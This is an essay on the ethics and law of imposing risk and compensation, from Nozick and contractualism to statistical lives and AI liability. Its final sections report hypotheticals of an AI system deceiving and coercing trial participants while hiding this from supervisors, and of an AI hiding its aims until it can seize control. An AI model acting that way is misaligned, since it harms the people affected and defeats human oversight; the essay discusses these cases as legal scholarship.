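In *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle*, Aldred (2012) argues that the option value argument misrepresents both uncertainty and irreversibility. He discusses a different basis for precaution, which interprets irreversibility as incommensurability and assumes Keynesian uncertainty, in which people lack usable probabilities. Lacking usable probabilities is a particular problem when the option value argument is applied to extinction. The calculations above assumed one chance in a thousand and a test of known accuracy, but we have no past human extinctions from which to estimate either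 number.

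## How compensation is supposed to make imposing risk permissible

The planner in the valley weighed gains and losses as if they all fell on one person. In most real decisions, some people gain and others bear the risk. Someone who drives to work creates a small chance of killing a pedestrian who gets nothing from the trip and never agreed to the risk.

If people had a right against every risk they hadn't consented to, almost everything would be forbidden. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* gives the example of pollution that may slightly irritate a stranger's skin. If our rights over our own bodies were equally strong against every intrusion, nobody could light a fire without the agreement of everyone it might affect. One solution is to let people impose some risks without consent, provided that they compensate anyone harmed as a result.

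### Crossing a boundary and paying for it

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictures a person's rights as a line around her and asks whether others are forbidden to cross it or may cross if they compensate her. By "forbidden" he means that someone who crosses faces a penalty on top of the compensation.

Nozick counts a victim as fully compensated if she ends up no worse off, judged by her own preferences. He also expects her to take reasonable steps to limit the damage. If a neighbour's bonfire destroys $5,000 worth of hay, but a sensible farmer would have moved some of it and lost only $3,000, the neighbour owes $3,000. Nozick admits to skipping some difficulties, such as what the payment should restore if the victim's position was already getting worse.

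One of Nozick's reasons for not allowing every boundary crossing that is compensated concerns the division of gains. Suppose a landowner would accept no less than $100 to let a neighbour drive cattle across her field, and the neighbour would pay up to $500. If they bargained, they would settle somewhere in between. If the neighbour may cross without asking and compensate her afterwards, he pays $100 and keeps the whole gain of $400. Nozick sees no reason why one side should always get the whole gain. The law could require the price they would have agreed on, but the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

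Nozick's other main reason is fear. A man who hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think it was worth it. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will pay you $2,000," he would spend the month afraid. An attacker could compensate his victim for the fear as well as the injury, but nobody would compensate the many other people who were frightened and never attacked. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding such acts. He doesn't think the same argument applies to someone who might take his car and compensate him fully, because that prospect wouldn't make him live in dread.

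It is a little puzzling that anyone would fear a package he considers good on the whole. Nozick answers that people fear parts of the package, such as the pain. But he concedes that people who grew up among random assaults might get used to them, in which case fear would not be a very deep explanation of why assault is forbidden. This seems a serious weakness, since most of us would still object to assault in a society that had learned to live with it. The argument from fear also has little force against an unnoticed risk, however large the possible harm.

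Nozick also mentions the objections that a general policy of crossing and paying disrupts people's plans and that the person who crosses may be unable to pay. Some injuries may also be beyond compensation, and a rule that permits injuries only if they are compensated in effect prohibits these.

### When asking first is impractical

People cannot always get consent first, though these objections might suggest that they should. The victims of an accident are often impossible to identify in advance, and even a known victim may be out of reach, like the man in one of Nozick's examples who is spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. Punishing every accidental boundary crossing would also make life very insecure for people with the best of intentions.

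He concludes that, roughly, an act is permissible if it has substantial benefits and arouses no general fear, and if getting consent would be impossible or would cost more than paying compensation afterwards. He admits that he hasn't found a precise principle.

Risk makes it harder to say what counts as a crossing, and Nozick doubts that the natural-rights tradition has any principled way to draw the line. One rule would be that an act violates someone's rights if the harm multiplied by its probability exceeds a fixed amount. In this tradition, stealing a penny already violates the owner's rights, so the amount can't be more than a penny. The rule would then count a one-in-a-million chance of a $500,000 injury as a violation, because its expected cost is 50 cents, fifty times the limit.

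Robert Nozick considers three rules for a risky act. Society could prohibit it, allow it if the people actually harmed receive payment (ex post compensation), or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk receives payment (ex ante compensation). Under the third rule, people can pool their payments and compensate the eventual victims in full.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed a system without individual payments, in which people let one another impose ordinary risks because everyone benefits from the same freedom. But a child who dies in a road accident never gets to enjoy the freedom that was supposed to make the risk worthwhile. Nozick thinks explicit payment would be fairer, though enormously cumbersome.

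People can also be owed compensation for being forbidden to impose a risk. A driver with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a ban puts him at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars. Nozick argues that the people who gain safety from the ban should compensate him for that disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. In his view, they would owe nothing to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on them. If he is right about the driver, a stricter rule against risk can create new duties to compensate.

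### Payment that could happen and payment that does

Economists often use a weaker test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

Suppose a new flight route is worth $10 million to passengers and lowers the value of nearby houses by $6 million. The route passes the test because the passengers could pay the homeowners $6 million and still be $4 million better off. It passes even if the passengers pay nothing, which leaves the homeowners $6 million poorer.

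Nozick uses much the same test, whether an activity "could pay its way", to decide which pollution a society should allow. But he adds that the people who benefit should actually pay. In his example of aircraft noise, the airlines or airports might soundproof nearby houses and then pay for any remaining loss in their value.

Passing the Kaldor–Hicks test shows that the gains are larger than the losses. A homeowner can accept that and still object to bearing a loss so that other people can go on holiday. Compensating her addresses this objection, which is why a rule requiring actual payment is stricter than one based only on the size and probability of the harm.

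### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

Contractualists derive a similar requirement from a different argument. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so we can't add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one. On this view, it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort.

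*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) applies the theory to ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly, including an Amish farmer called Jeb. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of losing an arm to falling debris.

Contractualists disagree about when to assess Jeb's complaint. On the ex ante view, his complaint is about a tiny risk, and it counts for less than what a traveller would lose if nobody could fly. On the ex post view, we should count the loss of an arm in full, because someone is almost certain to suffer it. That person's complaint outweighs any one traveller's, so flying would be impermissible without compensation.

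Rahul Kumar, who holds the ex ante view, thinks flying is permissible if airlines take due care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. Yunmeng Cai similarly wants a guarantee that compensation will reasonably reduce victims' harm. Endörfer agrees that victims should have such a guarantee but argues that the ex ante view can't explain why.

Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for a lost arm. With ten expected victims, ex post compensation costs $5 million on average. Paying each of the ten million people 50 cents ex ante also costs $5 million. Before the accident, either scheme is worth 50 cents to Jeb, so if he cares only about averages, he has no reason to prefer either one. If the ex ante payment rises to $1, he should prefer it. Suppose the debris then hits him and he loses an arm, having received only $1. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell him that nobody owes him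 anything more, and calls this the callousness objection.

One reply is that we would still have a duty to help Jeb, as we would anyone who was badly hurt. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the duty covers only a ride to hospital, Jeb is left far worse off than he needs to be. If it is generous enough to make up for the arm, then the ex post view would permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids less.

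Cai suggests that guaranteed compensation would relieve people's fear of ending up uncompensated. Others might say that many people are risk-averse and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer replies that a somewhat larger payment in advance, such as $10,000 a person, could outweigh either consideration. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, or a substantial $1,000 per passenger if a hundred million passengers shared the cost. But someone facing a one-in-a-million risk would probably settle for much less. At $5 a person, each passenger would pay 50 cents, and Endörfer's reply looks sound.

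Paying Jeb both ways doesn't help the ex ante view either. The two payments together are worth $1 to him in advance, so he would have no reason to reject a scheme that paid everyone $1 and victims nothing more.

The pool that Nozick described somewhat weakens the objection. If the farmers pooled their 50 cents, they could give ten victims $500,000 each. Leaving Jeb with his 50 cents is less obviously callous if he had a real chance to join such a fund and turned it down. Endörfer holds that even if Jeb chose the cash, only ex post compensation is justifiable, which seems to give his choice too little weight. But hardly anyone would set up a fund to manage 50 cents per person, so Jeb probably never had that choice.

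The ex post view also has a gap when harms come all at once. Endörfer applies it in full only where it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer the harm. If the risks to the ten million are independent, the chance that debris hits at least one of them is above 99.99 percent. Suppose instead that a single accident, with a chance of one in a million, would injure all ten million together. Each person's risk and the average number of victims are unchanged, but almost certainly nobody will be hurt. The harm is no longer foreseeable in his sense, and he leaves open how much to discount it. The view may therefore place much weaker limits on risking a rare catastrophe than on risking scattered accidents. If the catastrophe did happen, paying the promised $500,000 per victim would also require $5 trillion at once.

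### Compensation as a toll

In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Railton (1985) criticises natural-rights theories like Nozick's for their treatment of pollution and risk. In a passage that Endörfer quotes, he complains that compensation becomes "a toll one must pay in order to get on with it". Someone who can afford the toll need not consult the people he puts at risk, so they have no say in the matter even if they lose no money.

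The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problem with a legal distinction. If a property rule protects my field, you need my consent to use it, whereas under a liability rule you only need to compensate me. Nozick's chapter on risk seems to treat rights as protected only by liability rules, which fits poorly with his insistence elsewhere that people are inviolable. Nozick saw the tension, and wrote that a system that allows people to cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation "embodies the use of persons as means". The fairest reading is probably that he permits this only as a concession for cases where getting consent is impractical.

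Contractualists can answer part of the complaint. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people aim a six-chambered gun with five bullets at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once, and pay for any injury. People could reasonably reject that rule because of the kind of conduct it allows, even if every victim received full compensation. This explains the objection to the gun case, but the airlines didn't ask Jeb for permission either. Contractualists still need to explain why failing to ask is an insult in the gun case but acceptable in the airline case.

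In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm distinguishes repairing a harm from righting a wrong. If Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle, a new bicycle replaces what Anderson lost but doesn't right the wrong of the theft, since Anderson would need the same replacement if the bicycle had rolled into a river.

She finds two ideas in Nozick's test and thinks neither closes this gap. The first is that compensation only has to leave the victim no worse off, which would let someone exploit a very poor person and compensate them with food and shelter. The second is that the victim wouldn't mind the harm and the payment together, but preferring something isn't the same as consenting to it. A voter who has read about only one candidate may prefer him for the moment, but that doesn't give anyone the right to cast her vote.

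Hayenhjelm thinks compensation can right a wrong if it expresses an apology. She describes a student dining club that wrecked restaurants after its annual dinners and paid generously for the damage, but evidently meant to do it again. She contrasts the club with a child who breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner all her seashells, which cover almost none of the cost but show that she is sorry.

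However, this kind of repair can't justify a risk in advance. A sincere apology includes an intention not to repeat the act, and an airline that will fly the same route tomorrow has no such intention. Hayenhjelm concludes that if imposing a risk violates a right, a promise of compensation doesn't justify it.

On a contractualist view like Kumar's, the airline doesn't wrong Jeb by flying over him with due care and a guarantee of compensation, so it has nothing to apologise for. It would wrong him if it refused to pay. The toll objection therefore depends largely on whether exposing someone to a small risk without asking is already a wrong, which a promise of payment can't settle.

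Hayenhjelm still gives compensation a more limited role. It may persuade people to accept a risk, or spread the burdens of a risk they have already accepted. If a whole society agrees to nuclear power, for example, it can compensate the people who live beside the plant. She adds that a society that sincerely regrets exposing them to more risk than everyone else may also have to make sure that the next dangerous project doesn't burden the same people.

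## Why compensation fails for death, and for the death of everyone

In the flight-path example, $500,000 was enough to make up for Jeb's lost arm. If the debris had killed him, no amount would have been enough, because he would not have been alive to receive or enjoy it. A rule that lets people impose risks only if they fully compensate the victims therefore has trouble with almost any dangerous activity, since such activities tend to cause some deaths.

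Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because once it comes we no longer exist. If he was right, the dead lose nothing, so there is nothing to compensate. *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life* rejects this view. The view also fits badly with Nozick's standard of full compensation, which requires that victims end up no worse off than they would otherwise have been. A woman killed at 40 would probably otherwise have lived for several more decades.

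### Who gets the money

When a driver kills a woman, his insurer may pay her family for their own loss. But if this payment compensated for the death itself, a driver who killed a woman without relatives would owe nothing.

Paying damages to a dead person's estate changes little, because even if a court bases the award on what she would have earned, the money goes to her creditors and heirs. A company that uses such awards to price a death can also end up with a very low figure. The Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives* recounts that Ford valued each burn death at $200,000, based on damages in wrongful-death cases. Ford calculated that a design change to stop a rear-mounted fuel tank from catching fire would cost three times the value it placed on the deaths, although the change came to only $11 a car.

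Paying heirs seems more like compensation if the victim cares about them. Suppose a father would willingly die if his disabled daughter received $5 million. Nozick judges compensation by the victim's own preferences, so the father may count as fully compensated if he dies and she gets the money. This seems to be an exception, but a narrow one, because most people would not agree to die for any sum paid to their heirs. Even in the father's case, the money does not restore the life he loses.

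Payment before death at least goes to the person who will die. A man who knew he would die in a year could spend a fortune before then, though few people would give up forty years of life for one year of luxury. Paying beforehand looks more promising when people know only that they face a small risk, because they accept money for small risks all the time.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $100 for a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they receive $1 million, and on average one of them dies. Economists divide $100 by 1/10,000 to get a "value of a statistical life" of $1 million for these workers. Estimates from real jobs are higher. The Regulatory Review's *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020) says the US Environmental Protection Agency bases its valuations on a figure of $10 million,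 and describes this as consistent with what workers receive for bearing risk.

Hardly anyone who took the $100 would sell his life for $1 million. A simple model from Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, helps to explain why. Suppose a woman with wealth w is otherwise certain to survive the period, values each extra dollar equally, and gets nothing from money if she dies. To accept a probability x of death, she needs a payment C that makes up for the chance that she won't live to spend anything:

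(1 − x)(w + C) = w, so C = xw/(1 − x).

If her wealth is $1 million, the payments are as follows.

| Risk of death | $1 million times the risk | Payment she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $100.01 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $111,111 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 90% | $900,000 | $9 million |
| 99% | $990,000 | $99 million |
| Certain death | $1 million | No sum is enough |

The two amounts nearly agree for small risks. As the risk grows, she becomes less likely to live to spend the money, and the payment she needs rises without limit. Hammitt and Treich therefore stress that the value of a statistical life applies only when changes in risk are small and similar across the people affected.

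The figure is also narrower than its name suggests. Greaves (2014), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, points out that the dominant methods count only what a life is worth to the person living it and ignore how her death affects others. Payments to heirs, by contrast, leave out what the life was worth to the person who died.

### Broome's objection

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, treats cost-benefit analysis as a compensation test like Kaldor and Hicks's, but supposes that the gainers actually pay. He also assumes that death is immediate and that nobody leaves bequests, which excludes the year of luxury and the father's bargain. Under these assumptions, no finite payment compensates a person for dying, so any project that kills someone seems to fail the test. The economist E. J. Mishan had noticed this problem in 1969. He avoided it by adding up what each person would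 accept as payment for her own small risk of death and counting the total as the cost.

Broome thinks this exploits people's ignorance. Suppose a government plans to close the only clinic for a rare disease that is fatal without treatment. The clinic's laboratory staff know who has the disease but haven't told them. People who think they have only a small chance of being among the victims will accept a modest sum, so the government can close the clinic cheaply if it keeps the results secret. If it announced the results first, no payment would satisfy the people who were going to die.

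In another of Broome's cases, one project will kill a single known person and another will kill a thousand people whom nobody can yet identify. Pricing the risk makes the second project look better. If people ignore risks as small as one in ten million, this method would assign no cost to a project that kills five random people in a country of fifty million.

In all these cases the government knows that *someone* will die, and that no sum would adequately compensate that person, whoever it is. *Regulation, Compensation, and the Loss of Life* (2012) similarly argues that a policy likely to kill someone doesn't pass the test merely because people could receive compensation for the risk.

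Mishan's defence was that each person knows her own interest best. If she is indifferent between avoiding a risk and bearing it with a payment, then that payment is the cost of the risk. This is a decent reason to think the bargain was fair when she made it. Someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay, knowing the danger, has not obviously been wronged if she dies. But she is still worse off than she would have been, which full compensation was supposed to prevent. Mishan's defence is also much weaker for people who never agreed to a price and whose price an analyst inferred from other people's wages.

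Another response is to blame the compensation test itself. Hammitt and Treich consider two people who each gain from a project that may kill them. Suppose each has $1 million, gains $400,000, and faces a 25 percent risk of death. Each then needs $333,333 in compensation for the risk, which is less than the gain, so the project passes. If they learn that one of them faces a 50 percent risk and the other faces none, the first needs $1 million and the second needs nothing. The average compensation needed rises to $500,000 and the project fails, although expected deaths and total expected well-being have not changed.

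Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, also blames the test. He argues that the badness of a risk of death is proportional to its probability, while money becomes less valuable to people as their death becomes more likely. Measuring the risk in money is therefore like using a measuring rod that keeps changing length. He thinks economists should have abandoned the test instead of turning to statistical lives to save it.

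The fact that no sum of money can compensate someone for their death doesn't show that death is infinitely bad, because part of the reason may be that money is useless to the dead. Broome's 1978 paper gives the example of roses. Perhaps no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, but that wouldn't show that a dry day is infinitely valuable.

### When nobody is left

Extinction removes every substitute for compensation that depends on somebody surviving. Heirs die with the people they would have inherited from. There is no court to award damages and nobody to pay them. The father who would have accepted death in exchange for $5 million for his daughter gets nothing he wanted, because she dies too.

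Losses that hit everyone also cannot be pooled. Jeb and his neighbours could insure one another with their 50 cents because nearly all of them would escape unharmed. If every contributor dies, nobody is left to collect, however large the reserve.

Money that arrives after a victim's death is equally useless to her whether one person has died or everyone has. When only she dies, money can still help her family. Extinction kills them too, so compensation can't reach them either. It would be a mistake to add their uncompensated grief to the total, because they don't live to grieve.

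### A hundred dollars each

People could still be paid in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose a project has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. Paying $100 to each of 8 billion people would cost $800 billion. If the project were worth $2 trillion to its owners, they could pay this and still gain $1.2 trillion. But if the payment were based on a value of a statistical life of $10 million, each person would receive $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk. The total would be $8 trillion, four times what the project was worth to its owners.

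Even the larger sum might well be too low. The workers were pricing a risk to their own lives in a world that would go on without them. Someone facing extinction also stands to lose their children and anything else they hoped would outlast them, so they have reason to ask for more. Prices would also vary widely. Someone short of food might take much less than $100, while others might refuse any amount, and a flat payment would undercompensate those who refuse. Many of the 8 billion are children who can't meaningfully agree to a price.

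The source of the money also matters. A company can pay compensation out of its gains. But if the world's governments ran the project and taxed their citizens to fund the payments, humanity would be paying itself. Some people might gain at others' expense, but the only compensation for humanity as a whole would be whatever good the project did.

For larger risks, the sums soon become impossible to pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models economic growth and extinction risk from advanced AI. In one version of the model, a planner acting for society would give up 87.5 percent of total consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Society's resources limit what it can pay to avoid a risk, but they don't limit what people could demand as compensation for accepting one.

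Broome's objection to pricing risk loses some of its force when a single event would kill everyone. If 8 billion people each faced an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of death, about 800,000 of them would die, and the government would know in advance that it was leaving that many people without adequate compensation. If they instead faced a 1-in-10,000 risk of one event that would kill them all, there would be a 99.99 percent chance that nobody died. Broome could reply that knowing a probability is only a kind of ignorance, and that the payments are worthless if the disaster is coming. But the government is just as ignorant, so it isn't exploiting anyone's lack of information. Payment beforehand is therefore somewhat easier to defend for an unlikely extinction than for scattered deaths, at least among people who accept the price. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that non-compensability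 would single out extinction.

Payment in advance can do very little to compensate future people. If the gamble goes well, a trust fund could pay them, but they will have lost nothing. If it goes badly, they will never exist, so the fund will have nobody to pay. Paying the present generation instead does not make up for whatever is bad about future people never existing.

### After the permission is gone

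A risky project that can't be justified by compensation may still be justified in some other way. Broome imagines a project that relieves great suffering for millions of people but is bound to kill somebody. It fails the compensation test, yet he sees no reason to call it wrong. He argues that the test can show that a project should go ahead, if the gainers actually pay, but can never show that it should not.

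In Endörfer's contractualist account, the near-certainty threshold applies to death too, so on the ex post view a possible death justifies prohibition only if it is almost certain that *someone* will die.

Even above the threshold, the number of people harmed can break a tie. Suppose speeding ambulances will kill one pedestrian, but two patients will die if ambulances obey ordinary traffic rules. The pedestrian and each patient have equally strong complaints. If society refused to let ambulances speed, it would give the second patient's life no weight, so her complaint justifies letting them speed. This argument works only if the harms are comparable, so an ambulance may not run a red light to deliver medicine for a cold.

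If falling debris would kill Jeb, and travellers would lose only their flights, there is no tie to break. Endörfer concludes that society should then prohibit air travel, unless there is some special justification for allowing it. He accepts that this is demanding, and suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over residential areas unless victims can receive compensation. But he thinks it would be more callous to let people gain minor goods in ways that will foreseeably cause others irreversible harm than to prohibit them from doing so.

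Endörfer's threshold gives an odd result for extinction. He describes a harm as foreseeable if each of n people faces a chance of roughly 1/n, and treats this as equivalent to saying that at least one person will almost certainly suffer it. The two descriptions are not equivalent when everyone would die together. With 8 billion people, a one-in-8-billion chance of extinction meets the 1/n description, because the average number of deaths is one. But even a one-in-three chance of extinction is far from certain to kill anyone. For incompensable harm, Endörfer relies on near-certainty, so his view could ban flights that will kill one farmer while only discounting the complaints of 8 billion people who face a one-in-three chance of death. The discounted complaints would surely still be strong enough to condemn that gamble, but the reason would then be the size and probability of the harm.

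Breaking ties by numbers could even favour risking extinction. If a project had a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone but would save a million lives, it would on average save more living people than it killed. Endörfer's rule compares expected numbers of similarly serious harms, so it would seem to favour the project unless the loss of future generations also counts.

US safety law has some standards that are stricter than cost-benefit analysis but don't forbid all deadly risks. Keating describes two of them in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*. Under a "safe level" standard, regulators must reduce a risk until it is no longer significant, whatever the cost. Under a "feasibility" standard, they must reduce it as far as they can without endangering the long-run health of the activity. Keating defends such standards by arguing that serious injury damages a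 person's ability to pursue almost any aim, while few benefits improve it to the same degree. In his view, only values of comparable importance can justify a significant risk of devastating injury. Applied to extinction, this view could allow a project meant to prevent another catastrophe, but probably not one that only made people richer. The feasibility standard looks much less suitable here, because it would let a risk of extinction remain whenever reducing it further would threaten the activity.

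### Why driving isn't forbidden

Driving also kills people, and nobody can compensate the dead. A theory that forbids imposing any risk of non-compensable harm would therefore forbid driving and much of ordinary life.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, avoids this result while holding that people do have a right against risk. He imagines driving in the country every Sunday for pleasure, which exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. McCarthy thinks the drive is permissible because rights are not absolute. For example, someone may take a little medicine from an absent neighbour to save her own life, though she then owes him for it. Infringing a right must do more good when the burden on the right's holder is heavier, so very little good is needed to justify imposing a tiny risk.

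This answers the paralysis objection, but it also gives up the idea that full compensation is necessary, since the drive is permissible even though Jones could not be compensated for his death. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would burden Jones about as much as the drive does, so McCarthy's account needs some way to combine his complaint with everyone else's. If the burdens simply add up, the good needed to justify the risk is enormous because the expected harm is enormous.

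People who want to keep a stricter rule can try to explain what is special about driving. One explanation is reciprocity, the basis of Fried's proposal. It works reasonably well between drivers, but not for people who only bear the risk, like Jeb. It also works badly for the risk of extinction if a few people impose that risk on everyone else, who impose nothing comparable in return.

A related reply is that everyone benefits from the practice, including people who never drive, because roads also bring them food and ambulances. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Time* discusses a broad version of this reply from Judge Williams, who argued that virtually everyone is better off in advance if the government uses cost-benefit analysis. But the people who bear a particular risk often don't share in the benefits. In *At Risk with No Benefit*, Waisman (2026) gives the example of someone who breathes a nearby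 factory's pollution and may gain nothing meaningful from its work. Shared benefit therefore justifies only some deadly risks. It also doesn't clearly separate the risk of driving from the risk of extinction, because a project that might kill everyone could also have large potential benefits for everyone.

Institutions survive one person's death and can respond to it. After a driver kills a pedestrian, the police can investigate, a court can hold the driver responsible and an insurer can support her children. Hammitt and Treich note that holding decision-makers accountable may require identifying the victims afterwards. None of this reaches the dead pedestrian, so compensation can't justify her death. These responses do help justify a road system that exposes people to risk, because the survivors can lower a speed limit or close a road where too many people die. If a decision kills everyone,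 nobody can correct it afterwards, and its justification has to rest entirely on what people knew beforehand.

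## Liability and insurance for damages that could never be paid

Damages do nothing for a dead pedestrian, but the prospect of paying them may persuade a driver to be careful. Suppose a $100 brake repair would cut his chance of killing someone by 1 in 10,000. If a court would charge him $2 million for the death, skipping the repair costs him $200 on average, so getting it done saves him money. If the court would charge him only $500,000, skipping it costs him $50, and a driver who cared only about money would leave the brakes alone. Liability makes people take into account the harm they might do to strangers if the award is large enough.

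No amount of money can make up for a death, so courts need another way to set the award. In *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, Cooter (2003) suggests basing it on what a reasonable person would spend to reduce the risk, calculated in the same way as the value of a statistical life. Actual awards seem to be lower than this method would give. In a 1996 survey of US state courts, the median award was $927,125 in the 28 motor vehicle wrongful-death cases that plaintiffs won, while the studies Cooter cites mostly put the value of a statistical life at $2 million or more.

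Raising the awards would help only if injurers could pay them.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if he can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way. Shavell's other example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

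Suppose an accident at the plant would cost other people $5 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. Equipment costing $80,000 a year would halve that chance. The equipment would save other people an average of $2.5 million a year but save the utility only $50,000, because the utility can't lose more than $100 million. Under strict liability, where it must pay for any accident no matter how careful it was, the utility won't buy the equipment.

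A negligence rule, under which the utility pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, works better here. If the court counts the equipment as reasonable care, buying it frees the utility from all liability, a benefit worth $100,000 a year to the utility. But if the equipment cost $1 million a year, the utility would not buy it under either rule, even though it would still be well worth having.

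Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself, since judgment-proof people have little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have to bear. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful otherwise. An insurer can more easily check whether a plant has installed a safety device than how well its operators are trained. Much of what makes an AI developer careful is probably also hard for insurers to observe.

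Against extinction, every company is judgment-proof.

### Geistfeld's doubled precaution

If payment after the harm can't compensate the victims, the law could require more spending beforehand. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues for this in *Compensation as a Tort Norm* (2014), which Keating reviewed for the online law journal Jotwell. Geistfeld starts from the idea that people are entitled to physical safety, so anyone who wants to endanger them has to buy the right to do so at a price they would accept. When the possible harm is death, no later payment can compensate the victim, so compensation has to be ex ante, meaning before the harm occurs. Geistfeld thinks it should take the form of money spent on reducing the risk.

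He sets the amount at twice the efficient level of precaution. If the efficient amount for a factory to spend on safety is $3 million under a cost-benefit analysis, it should spend $6 million when it puts strangers' lives at risk. The first $3 million reduces the harm efficiently, and the second $3 million buys the right to impose the remaining risk. The rule doesn't apply between people who have a contract or who impose similar risks on one another.

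Geistfeld argues directly for treating non-compensable harm more strictly than its size and probability require. But Keating asks why the multiple should be two, when people who own a right can normally ask any price for it. This objection seems right, and Geistfeld's case for some extra precaution is stronger than his case for doubling it. Keating also finds it odd to call the extra precaution compensation, since a factory that eliminates a risk has no risk left to compensate anyone for. That objection is less damaging if some risk always remains, because the factory's neighbours do get something in exchange for bearing it.

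Enforcement is also a problem, because negligence law usually acts after somebody has suffered harm. A developer that neglected its duty and caused extinction would never face a court, so in that case someone would have to enforce the doubled standard in advance.

### Weil's punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to use liability to reduce the risk of AI catastrophes, even though he argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he calls such harms "practically non-compensable". They include extinction, disasters after which the courts no longer work, and disasters that would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance.

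Harm is practically non-compensable when the liable party can't pay the damages, which is different from harm that money can't make good. A million broken wrists could be practically non-compensable even if money could make up for each one. A large company can usually pay the award for a single death, but the award doesn't compensate the person who died.

In the interview, Weil imagines a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million and ignore future generations, the expected loss is $80 billion, while the expected gain is $50 billion. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $500,000, so it would go ahead.

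Weil proposes that courts charge the company for the risk of catastrophe when the same conduct causes a smaller accident that everyone survives. They would do this through punitive damages, which they can already award on top of compensation in some cases.

A system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 quadrillion in harm (about 100 million deaths valued at $10 million each) has an expected harm of $1 billion. If its developer can expect ten smaller accidents of the same kind, courts should add $100 million to the award in each. On average, the developer would then pay for all the catastrophic risk it created, even though it would pay nothing if the catastrophe happened. For the extinction risk above, courts would add $8 billion per accident.

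*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical accident. An AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. That amount is divided among the participants, so each receives a further $20 million.

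Not every accident reveals the same danger, and the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* allows for this. The punitive award is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected catastrophic harm, C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer could expect to cause. E_P measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is its average over all the compensable harms. Suppose five of the ten accidents involve deception, and preventing them would reduce the catastrophic risk in proportion. The other five are billing errors, and preventing them would not reduce that risk. Then E_A is one half, so each deception case carries $200 million and the billing errors carry nothing.

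The charge equals the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Weil wants to keep developers from nearly ignoring non-compensable harm, whereas Geistfeld wants them to give it extra weight. Weil's scheme also does little to justify imposing the risk on everyone else, since the money goes to the people hurt in the small accidents and the rest of humanity bears the same danger without compensation.

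### Objections to Weil's scheme

A catastrophe may come without any smaller accident first, for example if an AI system hides its aims until it can seize control. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, accepts that this limits how much harm punitive damages can cover. If there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, they can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are ten, only up to ten times that loss. In the AXRP interview he puts the limit of current policies at around $10 billion, so the two ceilings would be $10 trillion and $100 billion, both far below the value of everyone's lives.

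In the $1 quadrillion example, if the chance of a smaller accident were only one in a hundred, the punitive award would have to be $100 billion for the expected charge to equal the expected harm of $1 billion. A company that could pay only $10 billion would face an expected charge of $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

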